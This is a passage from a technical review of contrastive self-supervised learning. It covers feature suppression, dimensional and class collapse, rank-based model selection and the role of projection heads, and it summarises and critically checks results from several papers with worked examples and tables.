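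Sound recordings are a natural counterpart to the two digits because they often contain two sources at once. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Whence the Voice?*, trained a contrastive model to match pictures with mixed soundtracks. They tested it by putting two video frames side by side, mixing their soundtracks, and checking which parts of the picture the model matched to the sound. The model located the dominant source in 61.7% of cases and the other in only 3.6%. But they defined the dominant source as whichever one the model located better, which builds part of the gap into the measurement. The test also shows only where the match was strongest, so the representation may contain more about the weaker source than these figures suggest.

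The clearest evidence on real data comes from *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026), a study of an audio model trained to match sound clips with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. The drop alone doesn't show suppression, because transcripts rarely say how the speaker feels, so the two views may not have shared the emotion. Tonmoy then continued training on 29,428 clips whose captions did name an emotion or a sound such as laughter, but emotion accuracy stayed at 21%. The captions also mentioned ducks, trains or rain, so the model could match each clip to its caption by the scene instead of the emotion.

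Next Tonmoy used a quarter as many clips, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions. The words could no longer separate most clips from their negatives. After brief training, emotion accuracy reached 50.8%, and keyword accuracy fell by five points. Proposition 2 predicts the direction of both changes, because the negatives share the same words but differ in emotion. The two sets of clips also differ in other ways, so Tonmoy returned to the 29,428 clips and changed only the captions and batches. Grouping clips with similar scenes did not help. Making the captions less varied, until they differed only in emotion, raised emotion accuracy by an average of 8.9 points over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell again.

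## Do dimensional collapse and class collapse remove label information?

Researchers notice feature suppression only when they test for the missing feature. Collapse is easier to detect because it bunches the vectors together, which can be measured without labels. Researchers cannot tell from this measurement whether label information has also been lost. Dimensional collapse reduces the number of directions in which the vectors vary, but many labels can still be recovered. Exact class collapse removes every difference between members of a class, so no classifier can recover a label that depends on those differences.

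### Reading collapse from the singular values

The covariance matrix records how the coordinates of z vary together. For N images it is

C = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

where z̄ is the average output. Its singular values are the variances of the outputs along a set of perpendicular directions, sorted from largest to smallest. Suppose z has two coordinates that are always equal, each with a variance of 1. Both coordinates vary, but every point lies on one diagonal line. The matrix then has a 1 in all four places, and its singular values are 2 and 0. The zero reveals a collapse that the separate coordinates hide.

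Jing and colleagues detected the collapse of SimCLR's z in this way, finding that some of the 128 singular values were practically zero. They then looked for the causes in networks simple enough to analyse.

### When augmentation varies a feature more than the data do

Take an encoder with a single linear layer, z = Wx, and let InfoNCE compare outputs by distance without scaling them to length one. Jing and colleagues show that under gradient descent with very small steps the weights change at the rate

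dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ₀ − Σ₁

Σ₀ measures how much different items differ from one another in each direction, and Σ₁ measures how much the two views of one item differ. Both are weighted sums with the same total weight, and in Σ₀ the nearest negatives count most. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)·exp(Xt). The weights grow exponentially in directions where items differ more than views do, and shrink exponentially where views differ more.

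Suppose the inputs have a horizontal and a vertical feature, and the average squared difference between items is 1 for each. Augmentation changes the horizontal feature by 0.25 and the vertical one by 1.5 on the same measure, so X is 0.75 horizontally and −0.5 vertically. If both weights start at 1, they change as follows.

| Training time t | Horizontal weight | Vertical weight | Vertical share of output variance |
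|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.61 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 20.1 | 0.14 | 0.005% |

By t = 4 the outputs lie almost exactly on a horizontal line, and the smaller singular value is close to zero. A linear classifier could still recover the vertical feature by multiplying its coordinate by about 7. The feature disappears completely only as training time goes to infinity, although a classifier with a penalty on large weights would fail much earlier.

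The mechanism is also weaker when both views carry the noise, as in SimCLR. Independent noise also pushes different items apart, so on an unweighted average, different items always differ more than two views of the same item. Only the extra weight on the nearest negatives, which differ less, can make X negative. That effect fades as the vertical weight shrinks, so the weight should settle at a small value instead of vanishing. In their simulation, with noise on 8 of 16 input features, singular values of W vanished when the noise was strong. They caution that in nonlinear networks, what counts as strong augmentation depends on more complicated properties of the data and on the network's capacity.

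### Why networks with several layers favour a few directions

Collapse also occurs when augmentation is mild, provided the network has more than one layer. Jing and colleagues analyse z = W₂W₁x, again without scaling z. During training the two layers align, so that each direction in which W₁ produces output matches one that W₂ takes as input. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the strengths of the two layers along such a shared direction, and let g be the amount by which items differ more than views do. Then

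dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²·g and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²·g

If the two layers have equal strengths in a direction, their product s, the strength of the whole network in that direction, grows at the rate 2g·s². In a single layer the growth rate is proportional to the strength, so with equal g, a direction that starts twice as strong as another stays twice as strong. With two layers the ratio grows. If g = 1 and two directions start at strengths 0.1 and 0.05, they reach 1 and 0.09 at t = 4.5, and 5 and 0.1 at t = 4.9, when the ratio has risen from 2 to about 50.

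The deeper their small simulated networks were, the more they collapsed, with or without nonlinear functions between layers. A single-layer network did not collapse. But g is positive in every direction here, so no direction's strength shrinks. The weak directions grow more slowly than the others, and the information they carry remains in the output at a smaller scale.

### What a low rank rules out

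The rank of a representation, meaning the number of directions in which it varies, does not by itself determine whether the representation retains information about a particular label. An encoder that outputs 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat has rank one, yet a linear classifier can use its output to tell dogs from cats without error. The encoder that placed four shapes at the corners of a triangular pyramid has rank three, the maximum for its three dimensions, but its output contains no information about colour.

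Dimensional collapse limits how many different labels a linear classifier can predict. For example, when the four shapes sat at the corners of a square instead of a pyramid, no linear classifier could separate the round ones from the angular ones. Dimensional collapse is therefore a greater risk when one representation has to serve many unknown tasks than when it has to serve a single known task.

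### Rank as a predictor of accuracy

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed using rank to choose between trained encoders when no labels are available. Counting the singular values that are not exactly zero is unreliable, because rounding errors alone can change the count. They instead take the singular values σₖ of the table of outputs z for 25,600 training images, divide each by their sum to get shares pₖ, and compute

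RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, although the number of nonzero singular values is still 4.

Part of their justification is a bound on squared error. The rank of a linear probe's output can exceed the rank of its input by at most one, because of the constant term. If K equally common classes each have their own output column, a probe on a representation of rank R therefore has a squared error of at least (K − 1 − R)/K per item. They conclude that the best possible training accuracy rises with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes, but this doesn't follow from a bound on squared error. For example, ten classes spaced evenly around a circle have rank 2, so the squared error is at least 0.7, compared with 0.9 for a representation with no label information. Yet a linear classifier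 that picks the class with the highest score makes no mistakes.

The experimental support is better. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods, including SimCLR, and varied the temperature, loss weights, learning rate and weight decay. Within each method, models with a higher-rank z generally had higher linear-probe accuracy on h, both on ImageNet and on other datasets. Choosing settings by rank alone instead of by ImageNet labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. When SimCLR's temperature was chosen by rank, a probe on z reached 56.5% on ImageNet, compared with 56.9% when it was chosen by labels. On the other datasets, choosing by rank did better, with 56.4% compared with 54.7%.

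The measure failed in several places:

- On satellite images all the models scored about the same, so rank predicted nothing.
- On photographs of cars, the best model trained with VICReg, a method without negatives, did not have the highest rank.
- Some models with full rank were simply bad.
- When they pretrained SimCLR on photographs of plants and animals from 8,142 classes, choosing the temperature by rank gave 27.1% on those classes, against 28.6% for the best choice.

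They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy, and warn against comparing the ranks of different methods. Even within a method, the correlation does not show that low rank causes the loss of information, because changing the temperature changes both the rank and the features the encoder learns. By the formula Torralba and Weiss derived, for instance, a high temperature leaves some features with no variance, so the lost information causes the low rank.

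### Rank loss follows the loss function

Collapse is strongest in the layer whose output enters the loss. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) trained SimCLR with and without a projection head and compared the singular values layer by layer. Without the head, the values fell sharply at the end of the backbone but hardly changed one layer earlier. With the head, the low values appeared in the head's last layer instead. The location of the collapse suggests that it involves a change in the last layer's weights.

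Manna and colleagues prove that if the last layer is linear, h = Wx, and its input x varies in every direction, then any collapse in h comes from the weights alone. The variance of h along an output direction p is (Wᵀp)ᵀ Σ (Wᵀp), where Σ is the covariance of x. This is at least the smallest variance of x in any direction times the squared length of Wᵀp, so it can be zero only if Wᵀp is zero. In practice the input is itself close to collapsed in some directions, and they concede that a small singular value could then come from the weights, the input or a poor match between the two.

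Their remedy adds a penalty, 0.1·‖WWᵀ − I‖², that keeps the rows of the last layer's weight matrix perpendicular and of length one. An earlier method, WeRank, applies the same kind of penalty to every layer. The figures are accuracies in percent, and those on CIFAR come from a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 84.5 | 52.8 | 45.82 |
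| No head, penalty on all layers | 84.9 | 52.6 | 44.68 |
| No head, penalty on last layer | 85.1 | 53.1 | 46.82 |
| With head | 86.1 | 56.3 | – |
| With head, penalty on last layer | 86.3 | 57.5 | – |

On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, the gain is exactly one point, although the abstract gives it as more than 1%. The tables don't include variation between runs, so gains of a few tenths on CIFAR may be chance. The penalty visibly raised the small singular values, but on CIFAR-100 it recovered only 0.3 points of the 3.5-point gap between training with and without a head. Most of the head's benefit must therefore come from something other than a flatter spectrum.

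Another of their experiments separates rank from label information more directly. They trained without a projection head and fixed some of the 512 output coordinates at zero, which forces a collapse of known size. Keeping only 200 coordinates lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 49.4% on CIFAR-100. The drop was larger on the dataset with 100 classes than on the one with 10, as one would expect if rank limits the variety of labels.

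### Collapsed outputs give training no direction

*Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2025) proves that InfoNCE has a gradient of zero whenever all the outputs are identical or lie on one line through the origin, so gradient descent does not undo this collapse. When the outputs are identical, the pull towards the partner cancels the push from the negatives. When they lie on one line, the remaining force points along the line, and scaling every output to length one removes it. After scaling, these outputs can take only two opposite values, so z can hold at most one bit about any label.

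The text also calls these configurations local minima. The proof does not establish this, and the claim is false for identical outputs. With three candidates and τ = 0.1, identical outputs have a loss of log 3, or 1.10. Keeping the views of each item together and moving different items apart until their similarity is 0.99 lowers the loss to 1.03, so a small disturbance in the right direction is enough to restart learning.

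Large steps can still drive training into such a configuration. In a simulation with 50 points in 50 dimensions, the points spread out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 but collapsed onto a line at a rate of 1. The paper also derives a safe range of learning rates centred on τ/2, but the derivation factors out a term that is not common to everything in the bracket, so the simulation is the better evidence.

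### Why positive pairs from one class merge

Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) pulls together the representations of photographs of two different dogs because they share a label, whereas SimCLR pushes them apart. Graf and colleagues proved in 2021 that the SupCon loss is lowest when all examples of a class map to a single point and the class points are equally far apart, as *Perfectly Balanced* recounts. The result assumes that the encoder can produce any arrangement of outputs and has enough dimensions for the points to be equidistant.

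Suppose each class has n members, which already sit at a single point. The loss pulls a dog towards each of the other n − 1 dogs with a weight of 1/(n − 1). It also pushes the dog away from every candidate in proportion to that candidate's share of the sum. The n dogs tie for the largest share, so each has at most 1/n. The pull between dogs is therefore always stronger than the push, and the loss doesn't separate them.

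Once all dogs have the same z, the argument about exact alignment applies, and z can't contain any information about the breed. *Perfectly Balanced* proves that the error in telling two subclasses apart approaches its maximum of 1 as the training data grow. The error can be this high because the theorem counts a prediction as wrong unless the correct subclass gets at least γ times the probability of the other, with γ above 1. A collapsed encoder gives both subclasses a probability of one half, so every prediction counts as wrong, even though ordinary accuracy would be 50%.

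### How much subclass information real encoders lose

To measure how much label information collapse removes, *Perfectly Balanced* trained encoders on coarse labels and then trained a linear probe on fine ones. The training loss for every encoder also included an ordinary classification loss on the coarse labels. On CIFAR-10, for example, the coarse labels were animal and vehicle, and the fine labels were the usual ten classes. After exact collapse, a classifier could distinguish only the coarse classes, so it could do no better than predict one fine class for each. The third column gives the resulting accuracy, assuming the fine classes are equally common. All figures are percentages.

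| Dataset | Coarse and fine classes | Best after exact collapse | SupCon | InfoNCE | SupCon with added repulsion within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 and 10 | 20 | 51.8 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 and 100 | 20 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 2 and 10 | 20 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 67 and 200 | 34 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

SupCon trails InfoNCE on every dataset, by 26 points on CIFAR-10 and by one to four points elsewhere. It still scores well above the level of exact collapse, so its encoders distinguish many subclasses in new images. The paper attributes the large gap on CIFAR-10 to the dataset having only two coarse classes, which makes collapse easier. But the handwritten digits also have two coarse classes, and SupCon trails by only three points there, so the difficulty of the images must also matter.

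### Class collapse and the optimiser

Graf and colleagues' theorem applies to an encoder's outputs on its training data, and an encoder can collapse on its training images without collapsing on new ones. Xue and colleagues prove this for a linear encoder trained with the supervised version of the spectral contrastive loss, when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training views. In this setting, every encoder with the lowest loss maps all training images of a class to one vector, but some of these encoders still let a linear classifier identify the subclass of new images almost perfectly.

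Such an encoder responds to the subclass feature, say a fluffy coat, and cancels that response on each training image by also responding to the random noise in that image. A new image contains different noise, so the cancellation fails and the output reflects the coat. The cancellation requires larger weights, so the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights does not respond to the coat at all, and no linear classifier on its output can predict the subclass of a new image better than chance. Whether class collapse extends to new images therefore depends on which of the lowest-loss encoders the optimiser finds.

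Gradient descent can learn subclasses before it reaches a collapsed solution. Xue and colleagues prove that it does so early in training if the subclass feature has a sufficiently large average across the data. The weights first align with the strongest direction among the class averages, and such a feature contributes to that direction. In simulations, the encoder separated all four combinations of class and subclass by epoch 45 and later merged the subclasses.

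They saw similar behavior in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with only the 20 coarse labels and probed for the 100 fine ones. Fine accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching about 80% for some classes, and then fell, while coarse accuracy did not fall. They prove that learning happens early and that the smallest-weight solution collapses, but no theorem connects the two results, and they only conjecture that simplicity bias causes the unlearning.

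An encoder trained with SupCon alone reached a fine accuracy of 26.1% on CIFAR-100, not far above the 20% that exact collapse would give. The encoder in *Perfectly Balanced* reached 56.1% with the same numbers of coarse and fine classes. Stopping time, the added classification loss and other training details evidently matter as much as the contrastive loss.

### How much repulsion prevents class collapse

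A common remedy is to mix the supervised loss with the ordinary contrastive loss, which treats only views of the same item as positives. When Xue and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 0.2, fine accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 26.1% to 41.4%. They also prove that, for the linear encoder, the solution of a mixed loss with the smallest encoder weights can keep both class and subclass information, whereas each loss alone would lose one of them.

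Lee and colleagues prove that, for the standard loss and m classes of n items each, every optimum of such a mixture gives all pairs from the same class one similarity and all pairs from different classes another. A single number δ between 0 and 1 determines both. The similarity within a class is 1 − δ²·mn/(mn − 1), so δ = 0 is class collapse and δ = 1 puts all items equally far apart, whatever their class.

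Substituting these similarities into the loss leaves a convex function of δ², so a short calculation gives the exact point at which collapse ends. The optimum keeps the members of a class apart only if

α > (E + mn − 1) / (n(E + m − 1)), where E = exp( m / ((m − 1)τ) )

For ten classes with 100 items each, the temperature has a large effect on this threshold.

| Temperature | Smallest α that prevents class collapse |
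|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.83 |

At low temperatures the threshold is close to 1/n. This agrees with the comparison of forces, because the mixture weakens the pull towards each class member to (1 − α)/(n − 1), which is less than the push of 1/n when α exceeds 1/n. At high temperatures much of the push acts on other classes, so less of it separates members of the same class. The theorem assumes at least mn − 1 output dimensions (999 in this example), but Lee and colleagues report that their predictions also held in experiments with fewer.

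Preventing class collapse does not by itself preserve subclass information. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, two dogs have a similarity of 0.54 at the optimum, whether both are fluffy or only one is. The fluffy dogs are therefore not grouped together, and a classifier trained on a few of them cannot be expected to recognize the rest. *Perfectly Balanced* makes the same point by applying a version of Saunshi and colleagues' swapping argument to the members of one class. Something else has to place similar dogs near one another, and augmentation seems to do much of this, since removing it from training lowered fine accuracy by 35.4 points.

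This matters in practice for rare subclasses, because a classifier can score well overall and fail on a small group within a class. *Perfectly Balanced* tried to help such groups without group labels, using photographs of celebrities. It clustered the representations, treated the clusters as guesses at the hidden groups, and trained a classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.1% with representations from SupCon and 89.4% with representations from the full method, which adds repulsion within classes and a network that reconstructs the image. However, the full method's clusters matched the true groups only slightly better (24.8 out of 100 against 19.4), so better recovery of the subclasses may not explain the whole improvement.

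## Does the information leave the whole network or only its last layers?

The arguments about exact alignment, and most of those about collapse, concern the projection head's output z, not the backbone representation h that researchers keep. If training removes information only in the head, h still contains it, and a label that no classifier can predict from z may be easy to predict from h. Experiments partly support this, since h keeps much more information than z but also loses some of what the augmentations change. Theorists disagree about why h and z differ.

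### Probes before and after the head

Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with extra augmentations and tested whether small neural networks could detect them in h and in z. They rotated images by multiples of 90 degrees, added noise, or applied a Sobel filter, which keeps only an image's edges. These changes differ between the two views, so the loss favours a z that ignores them. The figures are accuracies in percent.

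| Question | Guessing | From h | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale? | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Which of four rotations? | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Noise or no noise? | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Edges only or whole picture? | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Both vectors had 2,048 numbers in this experiment, so z did not lose rotation and noise merely by being smaller.

The colour row does not fit the idea that the head removes everything the augmentations change. One view in five is grey, so always guessing "not grey" is right 80% of the time, and knowing whether a view is grey is worth 0.72 bits. A classifier that errs 2.6% of the time leaves at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty, so the head output keeps at least 0.55 bits, or about three quarters of the total. One possible reason is that colour distortion leaves some of the original colour behind. In 64% of pairs neither view is grey, and if their tints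 are still similar, the encoder can use the tint to match them. A grey view then stands out because it has no tint. The result shows that z records whether a view has any colour, but not that it records which colours.

The rotation score for h, 67.6%, is far above guessing but harder to interpret, because the comparison includes no network trained to recognise rotations. The score could fall short of 100% because h has lost part of the information or because the angle is hard to judge in some photographs.

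A linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet classes was more than 10 points higher on h, the backbone's output, than on z, the projection head's output. Compared with training under a nonlinear head, training without a head lowered accuracy on h by more than 10 points, and training with a linear head lowered it by about three. The size of z made little difference. The backbone's last layer is therefore a much better representation when a few layers, discarded after training, separate it from the loss.

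Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, found gaps of up to 30 points between h and z on ImageNet across several methods of training without labels. In an earlier study, which they cite, they used a generative model to reconstruct pictures from each vector and found that h kept most of the information about a picture, much of which was missing from z.

### How a head cancels the differences between views

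Suppose the head is a single matrix, z = Wh, and two views of an item have backbone representations h and h + d. If W maps d to zero, both views get the same z, however large d is. Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove that a linear head can align all pairs perfectly in this way. (They also state that it is the only way, which is too strong. Cosine similarity ignores length, so d may also lengthen z without turning it.)

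If the differences d span k of the 512 directions in h, a head that cancels them all has a rank of at most 512 − k. A head with 128 outputs already cancels at least 384 directions, so its rank must fall below 128 only if k is greater than 384. When Cosentino and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with such a head, stronger augmentations lowered the rank of the head's weights, but h still varied in nearly all of its 512 directions, so the collapse occurred in the head and not in the backbone. Classification from h was most accurate with the strongest augmentations, which included crops as small as 8% of the image.

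A linear head cancels the same directions for every image, so the backbone has to align the effects of augmentation across all images. A head with ReLU layers (which set negative values to zero) acts as a different matrix in each region of its input space, so it can cancel one direction for flowers and another for cars. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that deeper and wider heads constrain the backbone less.

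*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested depth directly, using SimCLR with a ResNet-18 backbone on CIFAR-10. The figures are linear-probe accuracies in percent.

| Layers in the head | From h | From z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 56.5 |
| 3 | 75.2 | 51.1 |

Each added layer made h better and z worse, and the gap between them grew from 4 points to 24.

In Chaudhry's theory, the head defines a way of measuring distance in h. A small step d in h changes z by Jd, where J is the matrix of the head's slopes at that point, so the squared length of the step after the head is dᵀ(JᵀJ)d. The matrix JᵀJ is called a metric. It is the same everywhere for a linear head but can vary from place to place for a nonlinear one. If z does not change at all under a continuous augmentation, such as a gradual change of hue, then every small step along that augmentation has length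 zero after the head and cannot be recovered from z.

To test how much real projection heads reduce sensitivity to rotation, Chaudhry rotated 15 CIFAR-10 images through 12 angles each and measured how much the resulting vectors differed in h and in z. The table also gives a linear probe's accuracy in predicting the rotation.

| | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage of squared spread across rotations | 22-fold | 4,015-fold |
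| Shrinkage of distance between rotated copies | 4.8-fold | 64-fold |
| Shrinkage of distance between classes | 3.9-fold | 56-fold |
| Rotation accuracy from h (%) | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| Rotation accuracy from z (%) | 37.6 | 34.9 |

Most of the shrinkage in spread that Chaudhry presents as direct evidence of flattening is a general shrinkage of distances. The distances between classes fell almost as much as the distances between rotated copies. Relative to the classes, the head brought rotated copies closer by a factor of only 1.22 in the ResNet and 1.14 in the transformer, and the ratios varied by more than that from image to image. The transformer's head shrank the distances between rotated copies far more than the ResNet's did, yet the probe lost only 6 points of accuracy in the transformer, compared with 15 in the ResNet. Accuracy is the better guide here because a small vector can still carry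 information.

Some rotation information remained in z in a form that the linear probe could not recover. On the ResNet, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added 6.0 points on z and 3.2 points on h. But the small network reached only 43.6% on z, compared with 55.5% on h, so most of the gap between z and h remained.

### Larger pretrained models

Chaudhry ran similar measurements on four published models whose makers had released the heads, none of them trained with InfoNCE. Two used DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The others used VICReg and Barlow Twins, which have no negatives and penalise correlations between the coordinates of z.

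DINO's heads behaved as the theory predicts. In the transformer version, the spread of z was about 1,300 times smaller than that of h under rotation and about 2,500 times smaller under changes of hue. These ratios include any overall difference in scale between h and z, but cosine similarity, which does not depend on scale, also rose by more than 0.2 from h to z for most kinds of change.

The heads of VICReg and Barlow Twins, by contrast, left the spread roughly unchanged and lowered the similarity between altered versions of a picture, typically by about 0.35. In these models h was more invariant than z, so discarding the head removes some of the sensitivity to augmentation instead of restoring it. Chaudhry's explanation is that the penalty on correlations forces z to spread out, and the head does the spreading so that the backbone doesn't have to. Flattening therefore results from particular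 losses, and the test doesn't show how strong it is in large models trained with InfoNCE.

### Why the backbone does only part of the job

None of this explains why h keeps the information. Chaudhry proves that z carries information about fewer augmentation directions than h, but the theorem assumes that h varies with the augmentation. If the backbone already ignored the augmentation, the head would have nothing to remove and the loss would be just as low. The minimum of the loss doesn't determine which layer removes the information, so the explanation has to come from how training reaches that minimum.

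Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, work this out for a linear backbone and a linear head trained with the spectral contrastive loss. Each input feature has a strength φ, augmentation randomises its sign with probability q, and every view also carries noise of variance σ². If the output is large enough to hold the feature, training gives it a weight in z of

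(1 − q)φ / (φ² + σ²)

and a weight in h equal to the square root of that. The square root arises because training balances the two layers, so that each contributes the same factor. This holds for the solution with the smallest weights, and for gradient descent with very small steps from a balanced start.

In an example with two features of strength 1 and no noise, augmentation leaves the first feature alone (q = 0) and usually randomises the second (q = 0.75). The first has weight 1 in both z and h, while the second has weight 0.25 in z and 0.5 in h. A linear classifier with unlimited labelled data could read either feature perfectly from either vector. But the weights matter when data is limited, because the number of labelled examples a classifier needs grows with the squared ratio of the longest vector's length to the margin, which is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the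 nearest point.

| Feature that sets the label | Ratio for h | Ratio for z |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Usually randomised | 5 | 17 |

z needs more than three times as many examples as h for the disturbed feature but is slightly better for the undisturbed one, so a head can also hurt. Xue and colleagues prove that h is better when augmentation disturbs the label's feature more than the others, or when that feature was very weak or very strong during training, since the formula gives a small weight at both extremes.

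If augmentation randomises a feature completely, a linear network gives it a weight of zero in both layers. A nonlinear network can keep the feature in its backbone. Xue and colleagues study a head that outputs zero for any value below a threshold. Training pushes the useless feature towards that threshold, and as the head's output for it approaches zero, so do the updates to the layer before. Under certain conditions on the starting weights, the feature vanishes from z but survives in h because these updates become too small to remove it.

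Xue and colleagues prove that with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the feature eventually disappears from h as well. They argue that the effect is negligible in practice, estimating that typical settings shrink a weight that training doesn't otherwise change by 0.01% over 100 epochs. But that estimate counts one step per epoch, and an ImageNet epoch has about 300 steps at SimCLR's default batch size. If we count every step and ignore the learning rate, the weight shrinks by about 3% over 100 epochs and 26% over the 1,000 epochs of SimCLR's full runs. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found that training SimCLR for longer lowered its accuracy on other datasets.

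Experiments agree qualitatively with the theory. Xue and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs, sometimes removed the digit from one of the two views, and then tested the encoder on plain digits. The advantage of h over z grew as they removed the digit more often. Heavier weight decay reduced this advantage, and with the heaviest decay h did worse than z.

They also replaced the trained head with a fixed one that only rescales h, multiplying its coordinates by 1, 1/κ, 1/κ² and so on, where κ is slightly above 1. On the digit task, accuracy from h was 77.0% without a head and 97.3% with either kind of head. On CIFAR-100, an encoder trained on the 20 coarse labels with supervised contrastive learning identified the 100 fine classes 21.8% of the time without a head, 30.2% with the fixed head and 36.0% with the trained one. Rescaling therefore accounts for all of the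 benefit on the digit task and about 60% of it on CIFAR-100. The fixed head would lose no information in exact arithmetic, but in practice it shrinks many coordinates to almost nothing, since even a κ of 1.1 multiplies the 512th by about 10⁻²¹.

In the same CIFAR-100 experiment, class collapse was also worst in the last layers. A linear probe scored 36.0% on h and 25.7% on z for the fine classes, but the two scores differed by less than two points for the coarse classes.

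### Stretching and shrinking the directions that matter

Any linear classifier on the output of a linear projection head, z = Wh, is also a linear classifier on h, so with unlimited labels the best linear classifier on z can't be more accurate than the best one on h. If W is invertible, the two are equally accurate. In practice, though, even a linear head changes accuracy. Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023), in *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, attribute this to whether the head stretches or shrinks the direction that separates the classes.

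In one experiment, a trained SimCLR encoder was frozen and only a linear head was trained on STL-10. The directions between class averages lined up with the directions the head stretched most and those it shrank most, and hardly at all with those in between. Raising the temperature made the head stretch the class directions more, and classification from its output z became more accurate.

To explain the switch, Gui and colleagues model h as two round clouds of points, one per class, centred at μ and −μ with a variance of 1 in every direction. Augmentation adds noise of variance s². For a simplified version of the loss, the head stretches the class direction when the temperature exceeds

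τ* = 2‖μ‖² / [ (1 + s² + ‖μ‖²) · log(1 + 2s²) ]

and shrinks it otherwise. Alignment favours stretching, because moving the two classes apart makes each pair look close by comparison. Uniformity favours shrinking, because two distant clumps cover the sphere badly. With ‖μ‖ = 5, the threshold is 1.7 for s = 1, 0.76 for s = 2 and 0.49 for s = 3. At a temperature of 0.5 or below, the head therefore shrinks the class direction unless augmentation scatters points about three times as widely as the class itself does. This fits the usual finding that z is worse than h, though the model assumes a frozen backbone and only two classes.

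Stretching can also lose information. At the optimum of the simplified loss, a stretching head keeps the class direction and maps every other direction to zero, so z would predict that label very well and be useless for any other. The heads in the experiment were less extreme.

Gui and colleagues show that a head that only rescales the class direction hardly changes accuracy when there are many labelled examples per dimension. When there are few, shrinking the class direction lowers accuracy and stretching it raises accuracy, because gradient descent tends to find classifiers with small weights, and a classifier needs large weights to use a shrunken direction. In this model, as in Xue and colleagues' linear one, the head makes the label harder to learn without removing the information about it.

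### Does a tighter bottleneck protect the backbone?

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that a good head should pass on as little information about h as possible beyond what the contrastive task needs. They model training as a chain, Y → input → h → z → R, in which R is the training target and each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its neighbour. Their main theorem is

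I(Y;h) ≥ I(h;R) − I(h;z) + I(R;Y)

They infer from it that reducing I(h;z), the information that passes through the head, improves h for later tasks.

The theorem can't support this conclusion. R depends on h only through z, so I(h;R) is at most I(h;z), as their own appendix proves. The first two terms therefore sum to zero or less, and the bound is never better than

I(Y;h) ≥ I(R;Y)

which holds in any such chain because processing cannot add information. A narrower head can raise their bound up to this value, which was certain in the first place.

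In the coloured shapes example, let h hold the shape and colour (3 bits), let R be the shape (2 bits), and let the label be the colour. The bound is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 bit if the head copies everything, and 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 bits if it passes on only the shape. The bound improves by one bit, but h holds exactly one bit about the label in both cases.

The chain is also doubtful. If R means the other view, as is natural to assume, it does not come from z, and the inequality can fail. For example, if the head outputs a constant, I(h;z) is zero and the bound becomes 2 bits, although the label has only 1 bit.

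What holds exactly, when z is computed from h, is

I(Y;h) = I(Y;z) + I(Y;h|z)

The last term is the label information that discarding the head recovers, and it is at most H(h|z), the uncertainty about h that remains once z is known. For a given h, I(Y;h) is fixed, so a narrower head can increase this term only by lowering I(Y;z). If a narrower head improves h, it does so by changing what the backbone learns, which these formulas don't describe.

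Separately, the experiments did find improvements. Ouyang and colleagues tried three ways of restricting the head in SimCLR with a ResNet-18 backbone. They added a penalty on an estimate of I(h;z), rounded each coordinate of z to one of 30 values, or used a sparse head that keeps only the most active 0.1% of its hidden units. The figures are linear-probe accuracies on h, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary head | Penalty | Rounded | Sparse |
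|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.47 | 87.73 | 88.50 | 88.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.12 | 59.38 | 60.16 | 61.99 |
| ImageNet-100 | 67.36 | 68.42 | 68.38 | 68.48 |

All nine changes are gains, mostly of about a point, and the same three restrictions helped Barlow Twins by up to 4 points. The tables don't include variation between runs, so the gains of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. Accuracy fell again when the restriction became too strong. These results show that the head's design affects the backbone, as the accounts based on rescaling and on depth also predict.

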